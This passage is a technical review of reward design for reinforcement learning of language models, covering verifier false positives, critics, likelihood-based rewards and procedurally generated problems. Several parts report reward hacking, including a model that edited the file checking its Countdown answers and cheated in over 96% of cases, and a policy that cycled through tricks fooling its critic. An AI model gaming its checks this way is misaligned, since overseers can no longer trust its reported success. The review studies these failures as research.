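Looking for such faults takes much less effort before training than after it. Ray (2026) does this in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* by giving the checker deliberately wrong outputs. In a toy example, a checker with only visible tests accepted 26 of 100 wrong programs, and adding hidden tests brought this to zero. The example is artificial because it included programs designed to fail on hidden cases, and for a real task someone still has to think of those cases.

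Giving partial credit for each test passed does not solve the problem either. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) examined why this reward helps less than one might expect. When no program in a group passes every test, rewarding programs that pass different tests pushes the model in different directions. These effects tend to cancel out, so the model makes little progress toward a fully correct program.

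### Learning only from failed tests

If a test is sound, one failure proves that the program is wrong, but a program can pass any number of tests and still have an error elsewhere. Xu and colleagues therefore propose training only on the failures, which makes failing programs less likely without ever directly reinforcing a passing one.

If all the programs in a group fail, making them less likely could push the model toward anything, including worse programs. Xu and colleagues multiply each group's effect by the share of its programs that passed. With two passes in eight, the weight is 0.25, and with none it is zero. A group in which every program passes has no failures to learn from, so it has no effect either.

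A second safeguard weakens the push as a failing program becomes rarer. If the program has probability p under the current model and p₀ under the reference model, the strength of the push is

2 / (1 + (p₀/p)^β),

where β sets how quickly it fades. With β = 1, the strength is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.18 when the current model is ten times less likely to write the program.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests with rewards from the public tests only:

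| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Failures only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO did far better with one attempt, but with 512 attempts it did worse than the untrained model, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Learning from failures barely improved the first attempt but greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once. The gains carried over to three other sets of programming problems, where average pass@16 was 29.5% after learning from failures, 23.3% after GRPO and 23.7% without training.

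Part of this advantage may have little to do with false positives. Penalising failures without rewarding particular successes tends to keep a model's outputs varied, which raises pass@k even when the tests are perfect. A related method that gives passing programs a small positive weight came second, with a pass@512 of 63.6%.

The method also needs a checker that catches most errors. On olympiad mathematics, the checker was a language model, and it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong solutions. GRPO did better than the method at pass@16 only on this benchmark, and only for the larger of the two models.

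Despite its false positives, GRPO was the better choice on CodeContests for someone who takes the first program the model writes. A high pass@512 is useful only to someone who can pick out the right program from hundreds of attempts, which requires the thorough tests that were missing during training.

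## Example answers that cannot be checked exactly

A collection of good poems cannot be used to score a new poem by exact match, because a good new poem matches none of the stored ones. The same is true of essays, written proofs and photographs of tidy rooms. By contrast, even a weak test suite returns a result for any program a model writes.

Collections of example answers that cannot be checked exactly are much larger and more varied than sets of questions with short answers, so rewards based on them could greatly increase the range of training prompts. But a learned model then has to score the policy's answers, and the policy can overfit to that model's mistakes as well as to the examples.

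### Successful end states instead of a reward

This approach began in robotics. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) gave simulated robots only examples of finished tasks, such as states in which a drawer is open, and called the problem example-based control. Eysenbach's blog post on the method, *Recursive Classification* (2021), describes the hand-written reward that earlier work had used for hammering a nail. It had separate terms for the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and whether the nail was in the board. An example of the finished state is easier to provide than such a reward, even for someone who is bad at the task.

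The method trains a classifier whose output for a state s and an action a is C(s, a). The ratio C/(1 − C) estimates the chance of solving the task in the future, and a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 makes later successes count for less. For an ideal classifier,

C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) p(solved | s) + γ E[C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over them. In words, the chance of future success equals a contribution from the current state plus γ times the same estimate one step later. This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for tracing later rewards back to earlier actions. The usual version has a reward in the place of (1 − γ) p(solved | s).

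Suppose γ is 0.9 and an open drawer stays open. The ratio x for the open drawer satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x = 1. The ratio is 0.9 one step before the drawer opens and 0.35 ten steps before, so the robot prefers actions that open the drawer sooner.

Nobody has to supply p(solved | s), because the examples take its place. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts, and the software stores each state, action and next state.
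2. The classifier trains on the success examples with a label of 1 and a weight of 1 − γ.
3. The classifier also trains on stored experience. If its current ratio for the next step is w, the label is γw/(1 + γw) and the weight is 1 + γw. For w = 0.5 the label is 0.45/1.45 = 0.31, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.45.
4. The policy shifts toward actions with a higher C.

On seven manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each, this method did better than all the earlier methods in the comparison. It learned to hammer the nail and to pick objects out of a bin, while none of the others made progress on either task. The closest competitor, which gives a reward of 1 in the example states and 0 elsewhere, made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

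In another test, the robot had to reach an object whose size changed on every attempt, so it could never reproduce a stored state exactly. It still learned the task, which means the classifier had learned something more general than the examples.

The classifier can also misjudge unfamiliar states, because many different rules fit 200 examples. If the robot's arm happens to be on the left in every example of an open drawer, the classifier can distinguish the examples from the robot's early experience by the arm's position alone. The robot can then score well by moving its arm to the left and leaving the drawer shut. More generally, training does not constrain the classifier on states that appear in neither the examples nor the stored experience, and the policy will tend to find any such states that score highly.

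Fresh experience limits this problem. Once the robot moves its arm to the left without opening the drawer, those steps enter the stored experience and their labels start to fall. In an idealised case where such a state leads only to itself, each round of fitting multiplies its ratio by 0.9, so less than a tenth of the ratio remains after 22 rounds. The success examples keep raising the estimate for open drawers, so the classifier has to use the drawer's position to fit both those examples and the failed steps. A classifier that researchers train once and then freeze doesn't get this correction. However, fresh experience also lowers the estimates for real successes that look unlike all 200 examples, because no example raises them again.

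Success examples also leave out how often people visited each state without succeeding. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level and a robot that works mostly near the ground. The robot would learn to prefer high shelves, although they may be harder for it to reach. The paper therefore also analyses a worst-case version of the problem, in which the best policy tries to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest ones.

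Anyone who can arrange or recognise a finished state can specify a task this way, but the estimate of success is only approximate. Eysenbach and colleagues report that the classifier's predictions were poorly calibrated even when the resulting policy was good, and that all the methods struggled with harder tasks that used camera images.

### Critics trained on demonstrations

For language models, the examples can be answers written by experts, and the policy's own outputs can serve as fresh negatives. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic reasons about that answer and the expert's, then either picks the one it thinks the expert wrote or declares a tie.

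In the maths experiments, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. If the two answers are equally good, guessing earns the critic 0.5 on average, so calling a tie earns it more. The policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random mixture of ones and zeros.

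These values also show how much exactness the method loses. A wrong answer that the critic picks over the expert's gets a reward of 1, while a right answer that ties with the expert's gets only 0.6. A wrong answer that never ties has a higher average reward than a tie if the critic picks it more than 60% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was a version of Countdown in which the model must make 24 from four numbers, and the second was DeepMath, a large set of maths problems. For the third, they used about 40,000 poems as demonstrations and had GPT-5 compare each new poem with the human one for the same prompt.

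| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems preferred to the human one, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Checker with the true answer | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

The critic nearly matched the checker on Countdown, where checking an expression takes one line of arithmetic. It was 8.7 points behind on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. The poetry result is encouraging because the reward did not involve GPT-5, so the policy could not have trained directly on GPT-5's preferences. But no person judged the poems, and the test set had only 256 prompts.

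The policy can overfit to the critic's current weaknesses. Without a store of old outputs, the policy cycled through tricks that fooled the critic, returning to each one once the critic could no longer detect it. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie, which ended learning. Cai and colleagues therefore drew half of the critic's training comparisons from a store of all the policy's past answers. On DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.3% with the store and 35.4% without it. Rewards still oscillated in the poetry experiment.

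Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a critic alongside a checker instead of replacing it. They multiply the checker's result, 1 or 0, by the critic's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. If a share h of the demonstrations and a share m of the model's outputs have some feature, an ideal critic that sees only this feature gives

D = h / (h + m).

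In the story-writing experiment, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of the model's stories after training on a judge's preference alone. If the critic used only tone, an ominous story would receive a reward of about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. This difference pushes the model back toward the human mixture. With the full method, the share of stories that a separate judge preferred to the human ones rose from 2% to 22%, and the stories stayed more varied than after training on the first judge's preference alone.

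The second experiment used 22,000 faulty programs, each with tests and a human repair. Training on both the tests and a critic's score raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone. The model trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs, while the one trained on both made small repairs much like the human ones. Training on the critic's score alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

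This last result seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding in *Escaping the Verifier* that a critic can replace the checker. The critics' designs may explain the difference. Damani and colleagues' critic scores a single output without writing any reasoning, while Cai and colleagues' critic reasons before comparing two answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.9%, almost the same as the 35.7% from supervised fine-tuning. When they removed the comparison, it fell to 36.9%.

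A critic can also catch shortcuts that a checker misses. In a version of Countdown where the model could edit the file that tested its answer, training on the flawed test alone made it cheat in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the critic, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the critic could use it to recognize the model's outputs. This explains why cheating fell, but not why it fell as low as 1%, since 10% of the demonstrations also cheated and perfect imitation would have left the rate near 10%.

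Multiplying the two scores, rather than adding them, mattered in this task. If a cheating output scores 1 on the test and 0.02 from the critic, the product is 0.02, but the sum is 1.02. An honest attempt that fails the test can get at most 1 under the sum, so cheating would still get a higher reward.

Critics can easily come to rely on superficial differences. When Damani and colleagues' critic was given complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung during training. Giving the critic short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. However, someone has to decide which features matter, and the critic cannot use anything the description leaves out.

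### Rewarding reasoning that makes the stored answer more likely

A third type of reward needs no critic and instead uses the policy's own probabilities to measure whether reasoning leads toward the stored answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the final answer in a rollout with the stored answer, then averages the probabilities the policy gives to the stored answer's tokens after that reasoning. The reward is this average minus the average for the same tokens with no reasoning, with negative results set to zero.

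They give the example of a question whose stored answer is "200". An exact checker gives 0 to both "199" and "1", although "199" is usually the better attempt. Suppose that each digit is one token and that the stored answer averages 0.25 without reasoning. With invented probabilities, the rewards could be:

| Rollout's own answer | Probabilities of "2", "0", "0" | Exact match | Product | Average minus 0.25 | Logarithm of the product |
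|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.10 |
| 199 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.35 | −2.63 |
| 1 | 0.01, 0.40, 0.49 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 | −6.23 |

The reward depends on how likely the reasoning makes "200", not on how close the rollout's own answer is to 200 as a number. Reasoning with a small slip near the end may still make "200" fairly likely, while reasoning that ends in "1" probably does not. In a group of these three rollouts, exact matching gives "199" and "1" the same GRPO weight, −0.71. The average gives them −0.08 and −1.18, so training hardly discourages "199". The logarithm gives "199" a small positive weight, +0.14, although the answer is wrong.

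The average can also hide a large change in the probability of an important word. Each probability assumes that the earlier tokens of the stored answer are already in place, so the later ones are often easy to predict. If one word decides whether a 20-token answer is right, and its probability is 0.99 after one rollout and 0.01 after another, the averages differ by only 0.049 when all other probabilities are the same. GRPO would still rank the two rollouts correctly in that case, but small differences in the probabilities of other words could reverse the order.

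Even so, an approximate reward can be better than a strict checker that rejects many correct answers. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. Its average on four general benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 56.1% with the probability reward and to 54.7% with a rule-based checker. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose from 40.5% to 48.5% with the probability reward and to 44.4% with the checker.

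People also marked answers to 50 general questions. The rule-based checker ranked a correct answer above a wrong one with a probability of only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The probability reward did better, even with a model of half a billion parameters. On maths questions, the checker already scored 0.95, so there was little room for improvement. In maths training, adding the probability reward to a checker raised the score on one benchmark from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered the score on another from 50.0% to 49.0%.

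Replacing the average with the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science and maths questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%. The product is the probability that the policy would write exactly the stored answer after the given reasoning, so on average it gives the same reward as exact matching, with less sampling noise. But it becomes tiny for long answers: at a probability of 0.9 per token, the product for a 200-token answer is about 7 in ten billion. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, therefore describes the logarithm as more practical for long answers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the logarithm, to distinguish rollouts more finely than a reward of 1 or 0 can.

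*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these formulas on short maths answers and on long texts. Only the logarithm worked in every setting. When a Qwen model with three billion parameters always chose the most likely next token, it scored 56.8% on MATH with the logarithm and 55.9% with ordinary rewards of 1 and 0. When it sampled its answers at random, it scored 44.2% with the logarithm and 55.4% with ordinary rewards.

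The logarithm penalises confident mistakes, which explains the drop. When the probability of the stored answer falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the reward falls by less than 0.01 under the product but by 4.6 under the logarithm. The model therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

On long proofs, training with the logarithm removed most of the reasoning. A Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and it then predicted the stored proofs exactly as well as a model fine-tuned on them with no reasoning. Two features of the method help explain this. The untrained model tended to give the stored answer a higher probability after shorter reasoning, so the reward favoured brevity from the start. Each update also has two parts:

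log π(a* | x, z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, z),

where a* is the stored answer, z is the reasoning and ∇ is the direction that makes a text more likely. The first part reinforces useful reasoning. The second is supervised fine-tuning on the stored answer, and it can raise the reward without any improvement in the reasoning.

A probability reward overfits because the policy being trained also computes the reward. A policy that has memorised "200" as the answer to a question gives it a high probability after any reasoning. Yu and colleagues remove most of this reward by subtracting the score the answer gets without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried using penalties to keep the reasoning long, but this made the predictions worse. They note that an earlier study did eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, with roughly ten times as much training.

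A single stored answer is also a poor guide when many answers are good. In a comparison by Cai and colleagues, rewards of this type raised accuracy on Countdown only from 2.0% to 2.2%. Judges preferred 3.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's poems to the human ones, compared with 25.0% for the critic. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities contained too little information. Another possible reason is that a Countdown puzzle can have several correct expressions. If the stored answer is 48/(19 − (11 + 6)), reasoning that leads to 48/(19 − 11 − 6) is just as good but may lower the probability of the stored answer.

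### Predicting the next words of a text

Any text can provide stored answers if the task is to predict its continuation. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cuts a text at some point and has the policy reason before it predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. For example, the stored continuation of "Electric force grows with charge" is "size".

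Rewarding a model for predicting how existing text continues could extend prompt coverage to almost anything people have written. The comparison is exact, but it tests whether the model guessed the author's wording, which is often a matter of chance. Suppose that "we can go over some" continues with "examples" half the time, "steps" 30% of the time and "methods" 20% of the time. If a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a policy that always predicts "examples" earns 0.5 on average, while one that matches these proportions earns 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Ordinary next-token training teaches the proportions, but this reward pushes the policy to give the most common continuation every time.

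Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason, rather than training one from scratch as the name suggests. They used the text of 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. Many tokens are obvious without reasoning, so they trained only on positions where a smaller model was uncertain. The table shows how often predictions on 200 held-out samples were right, grouped by the difficulty of the position.

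| Prediction | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, after reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, after reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Most of the training went into making reasoning usable for an unfamiliar task. The gain over direct prediction was three to four points, and each prediction required a passage of reasoning.

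On other tasks, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 reasoning problems, the trained model scored 56.3% and the starting model 51.2%. After both models received further reinforcement learning on 256 problems with checkable answers, they scored 58.3% and 52.7%. Dong and colleagues present the trained model as a better foundation for later training, but almost all of the difference existed before this later training.

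Several later methods still use text as the answer key but change what the model predicts or how they calculate the reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment instead of the next token, and reports substantial gains in mathematics and general subjects. *RLP* (2025) adds a graded reward for reasoning during pre-training, on any kind of text. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts the approach to models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, and concentrates updates on tokens that are hard to predict.

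*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) uses a reward that depends less on exact wording. The model writes five tokens and is rewarded according to how similar its internal representation of them is to its representation of the real continuation, so a paraphrase can earn nearly as much as the original words. But a model may also represent "increases" and "decreases" similarly, because they appear in the same kinds of sentence. It would then receive nearly the same reward for a true statement and its opposite.

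## More problems of one kind versus more kinds of problem

Existing text provides a wide variety of prompts but only a rough check on a model's answers. A program that generates problems can check every answer exactly and never runs out of problems, but they are all of one kind. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed dataset with 400 such programs and measured how the number of programs affects what a model learns.

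### Programs that write and check problems

Each program, or generator, has three parts: a text template with gaps, a procedure that fills the gaps at random, and a checker. In the sorting generator, for example, the model has to put a list of numbers in ascending order. At difficulty level d, the list has roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, which is three at level 0 and about 20 at level 20.

The checker sorts the list itself and compares the result with the model's answer. If x of the N numbers are in the right place, the reward is (x/N)¹⁰. With ten numbers, one mistake cuts the reward to 0.35 and five mistakes cut it to 0.001. An answer that the checker can't read as a list gets −1, and a list of the wrong length gets −0.5.

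Other generators can check an answer without solving the problem. The integration generator makes up a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the checker only has to differentiate the model's answer. The Sudoku generator blanks out cells in a complete grid. Its checker accepts any grid that obeys the rules, so a correct answer doesn't have to match a stored one.

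When a program can generate endless new problems of one kind, a model can't rely on memorising the answers, so it does almost as well on new problems from that program as on the ones it trained on. That result doesn't show whether practice on multiplication helps with scheduling or logic.

### One generator or 256

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of the 400 generators at random and drew 50 problems from each, which gave a test of 2,500 problems. From the remaining generators they built four training collections, each containing the one before:

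| Generators | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | The same, plus division, sorting and a number game |
| 16 | The same, plus 12 others, including shortest paths and logical satisfiability |
| 256 | The same, plus 240 others |

Zeng and colleagues trained four models on each collection with identical settings. One was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters: a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and the DeepScaleR and ProRL models, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. In their training curves, all four models reached higher accuracy on the held-out generators when trained on larger collections.

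The small collections did worse because they contained too few kinds of problem. The number of problems was not the limit, since multiplication alone can supply as many as needed.

This transfer may be narrower than the test results suggest, because some held-out generators have close relatives among the 256. For example, CountdownClose was in the test and CountdownEqual was in the training collection. A larger collection is more likely to include such a relative, so part of its benefit may come from practising nearly the same task. The 400 generators also come from one team and share its conventions for answers. There was only one collection of each size, so training on a single generator other than multiplication might have given better or worse results.

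### Levels of one game

Zeng and colleagues compare their result to earlier work on video games, which measured something slightly different. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player has to reach a coin in a randomly generated level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. The agents overfitted heavily with fewer than about 4,000 levels, and some gap between training and test performance remained even at 16,000.

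*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the measurement to 16 games, a benchmark called Procgen. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) also states that agents may need thousands of variants.

All the levels of a game come from one generator, so these experiments varied the number of problems of one kind. They measured how many levels an agent needs before it plays new levels of the same game as well as the old ones. An agent can reach that point and still have learned the wrong thing. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the coin was put elsewhere, trained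 agents often ran past it to the end of the level. More levels from the original generator would not have corrected this, because running to the right earned the reward on all of them.

The game-playing agents needed thousands of levels, far more than the handful of maths problems that were enough for some language models. The agents started with random parameters and had to learn everything from the rewards, while the language models could already do most of their task.

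### Raising the difficulty as the model improves

A generator can also keep its problems at a useful difficulty, which a fixed dataset cannot do. RLVE keeps a separate range of difficulty levels for each generator and draws every new problem from that range. Training starts at level 0. After at least 128 rollouts at the current top level, RLVE calculates the model's accuracy there and raises the top level by one if the accuracy is 90% or more. The range spans at most four levels, so when the top reaches 5, the bottom rises to 2 and the easiest problems drop out.

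Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive difficulty with three fixed ranges, training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting alone or multiplication alone. With levels 0 to 1, the model mastered every problem and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, only a small share of the problems were of a useful difficulty. The formula for list length explains this for sorting, since half of the problems would have more than about 350 numbers and the longest about 41,000. Levels 0 to 20 matched the test problems exactly, an advantage nobody would have in practice, but adaptive difficulty still did about as well or better.

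A single fixed difficulty range works even less well for many generators at once. After 400 steps of adaptive training on 256 generators, the top difficulty levels ranged from 0 to 12. On some generators, the models had not yet reached 90% accuracy on the easiest problems, while on others they had advanced to much harder ones. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 for every generator gave lower accuracy than adaptive ranges. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues) also adapts the difficulty during training, using generators that it builds automatically from programming problems.

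### The gain over more training on the old dataset

The ProRL model had trained for over 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems, until it almost stopped improving. Training it on all 400 generators for about 1,100 more GPU hours raised its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing on the original dataset instead raised the average by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours.

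This is good evidence that new problems can help a model that has stopped learning from its old ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of having many generators, because the two runs also set difficulty differently, and there was no comparison run with fewer new generators, such as 16 instead of 400.

A second comparison used the same training settings for both datasets and started from a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Training on the generators beat training on DeepMath, the large set of maths problems, by about two points on the same six benchmarks. The advantage was clearest in programming and logic. On AIME the two were about equal, although none of the generators targeted competition mathematics. Building DeepMath took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours.

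### The same comparison on other tests

Three other experiments varied the number of kinds of problem while keeping the total number of problems roughly constant. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 418 generators and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 16,000 problems from 25, 100 or 400 of them. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar model on up to ten optimisation tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on problems from either 50 or 300 generators.

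| Experiment | Test | Untrained | After training, by number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | BBH, 23 reasoning tasks | 65.9 | 25: 71.2; 100: 69.9; 400: 75.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Average of five benchmarks | 50.4 | 3: 53.0; 5: 52.9; 7: 53.1; 10: 53.6 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Average of six benchmarks | 49.2 | 50: 50.2; 300: 50.4 |

In each case, training on the fewest kinds of problem produced more than half of the improvement. Only He and colleagues found a large benefit from adding more kinds, and even in their study 100 generators did worse than 25.

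Their result also depends on how they chose the topics. They showed the language model one problem from each BBH task, among other sources, and asked it for related keywords, which became the subjects of the generators. The full set of generators therefore covers the test's topics much better than a random 25 of them do. Worked examples in the prompt could also supply some of what the model learned. Three examples raised the untrained model's score to 70.4% and lowered the trained model's to 73.2%, which cut the difference from 9.3 points to 2.8.

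Li and colleagues conclude that variety improves generalisation more than quantity does, but their results support this only weakly. Going from three tasks to ten added 0.6 points, and training on the route-finding task alone reached 52.9 in the best configuration, about the same as training on five tasks. Training on 17,000 ordinary maths problems reached 53.9, slightly more than training on all ten optimisation tasks. The benchmarks are also too small to measure differences of this size reliably. The 4.1-point gain on GPQA Diamond, for example, is eight questions out of 198.

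These results are compatible with the clear trend Zeng and colleagues found. They started from a single generator, where adding other kinds of problem should help most, and they took their test problems from the same suite as the training problems. The later experiments mostly started with more kinds and tested on benchmarks from elsewhere. Adding kinds of problem seems to help less when the training set is already varied, and also when the test has little in common with the added problems.

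Agents that operate computers show a similar pattern. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compared training on 10 simulated websites with training on 80, using 3,000 recorded solutions in both cases, and found that using more websites helped modestly. Doubling the solutions for the 80 websites to 6,000 also helped. The models in this test learned by copying a stronger model's solutions, so the results concern supervised training rather than training with rewards.

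In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming contest problems. It also had a higher pass@10 on programming. The two sets differed in origin as well as variety, so either difference could explain the results.

### Combining generators

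Xiang and colleagues made additional problems by chaining the same generators together. Two generators can be chained if the second accepts the type of output that the first produces. For example, sorting the list [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], reversing that gives [3, 2, 1], and taking running totals gives [3, 5, 6].

Such a chain can become several types of problem. In one, the model works out every intermediate result, and its reward is the fraction it gets right before its first mistake, so two correct steps followed by an error earn 2/3. In another, the model is given only the first list, [3, 1, 2], the last list, [3, 5, 6], and the three operations in shuffled order, and must find an order that turns the first list into the last. Any order that works earns the reward. In a third type, the model solves several unrelated problems together, and in a fourth, it picks the right operations from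 a set that includes unnecessary ones.

The four-billion-parameter model scored 50.8 when trained on combined problems from 50 generators, slightly above the 50.4 it scored with separate problems from 300 generators. With combined problems from 300 generators, it scored 51.9. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 50.2 with combined problems from 50 generators, compared with 48.8 with separate problems from 300.

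Training reward, by contrast, rose faster and stayed higher with separate problems, although the test average soon levelled off at about 50.5. Separate problems are easier, so a high reward on them is weak evidence of which dataset improves the model more.

Both runs used the same number of problems, but the combined problems gave the model more practice because each usually contained several smaller ones. Average scores for chains of two to six steps all fell between 50.7 and 51.2, with no clear trend as the chains got longer.

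### Varied solutions before reinforcement learning

Variety can also come from the solutions a model is trained on before reinforcement learning. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) described each correct solution by its sequence of steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result. They selected two equally large sets of solutions from one pool, one with varied sequences and one with similar sequences. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMo 3 7B on each set, then trained both copies with the same reinforcement learning on 384 of the RLVE generators.

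On the 321 generators absent from fine-tuning, the copy that had studied varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 than the other copy. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other copy missed and missed only 53 that the other solved. It also did better on problems harder than any in either stage of training. But reinforcement learning had included all 384 generators, so this result reflects how well the model learned from them, not how well it transfers to kinds of problem it had never practised. The result also comes from a single run of each type.

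Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with several approaches is more likely to solve a hard problem at least occasionally, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. They checked this before reinforcement learning by having each model attempt 64 maths prompts eight times. The model trained on varied solutions produced both right and wrong answers on 35 prompts, compared with 30 for the other model. This difference fits their explanation but is too small to establish it.

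Another of their experiments compared variety in solutions with variety in problems. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions from one, six or twelve other models, for problems from either 16 or 399 generators, and then applied reinforcement learning on a different collection of puzzles. Using solutions from twelve models instead of one raised the final pass@64 on new puzzles by about 18 points. Increasing the number of generators from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when the solutions came from twelve models. More kinds of problem may therefore matter less when the model already knows many ways to approach a problem.

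### Changing the rules after training

New problems can also differ from the training problems in their rules. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this with two tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). In one, a model had to make 24 from four playing cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed version. In the other, the model had to follow a route through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north", and the changed version used "left" and "right".

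These are the scores under the changed rules for the versions of the tasks that used only text:

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Route | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning helped under rules that the model had not practised, while further supervised training reduced its route-following score to nearly zero. Even for this experiment, though, the title's contrast is too simple. The model needed some supervised fine-tuning first, because otherwise it did not follow instructions well enough for reinforcement learning to work. And a model that keeps answering "north" when the instructions ask for "left" or "right" will fail almost every time, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that it has forgotten how to read a route.

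*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) makes this objection in detail, attributing much of the failure to training prompts that always state the same rules in the same words, so the model can ignore them. Supervised fine-tuning generalised well to changed instructions when the training data included varied instructions. Adding worked reasoning helped with harder problems, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often restores abilities that supervised fine-tuning has damaged, but cannot fully restore them when the earlier overfitting is severe.

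Li and colleagues' optimisation experiment seems to support the original claim, but its runs differed in more than the training method. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the five other benchmarks by 3.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions lowered it by 12.0. The supervised run used a learning rate 25 times as high and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The resulting model scored 18.7% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of the drop probably came from damage to the way the model gave its answers.

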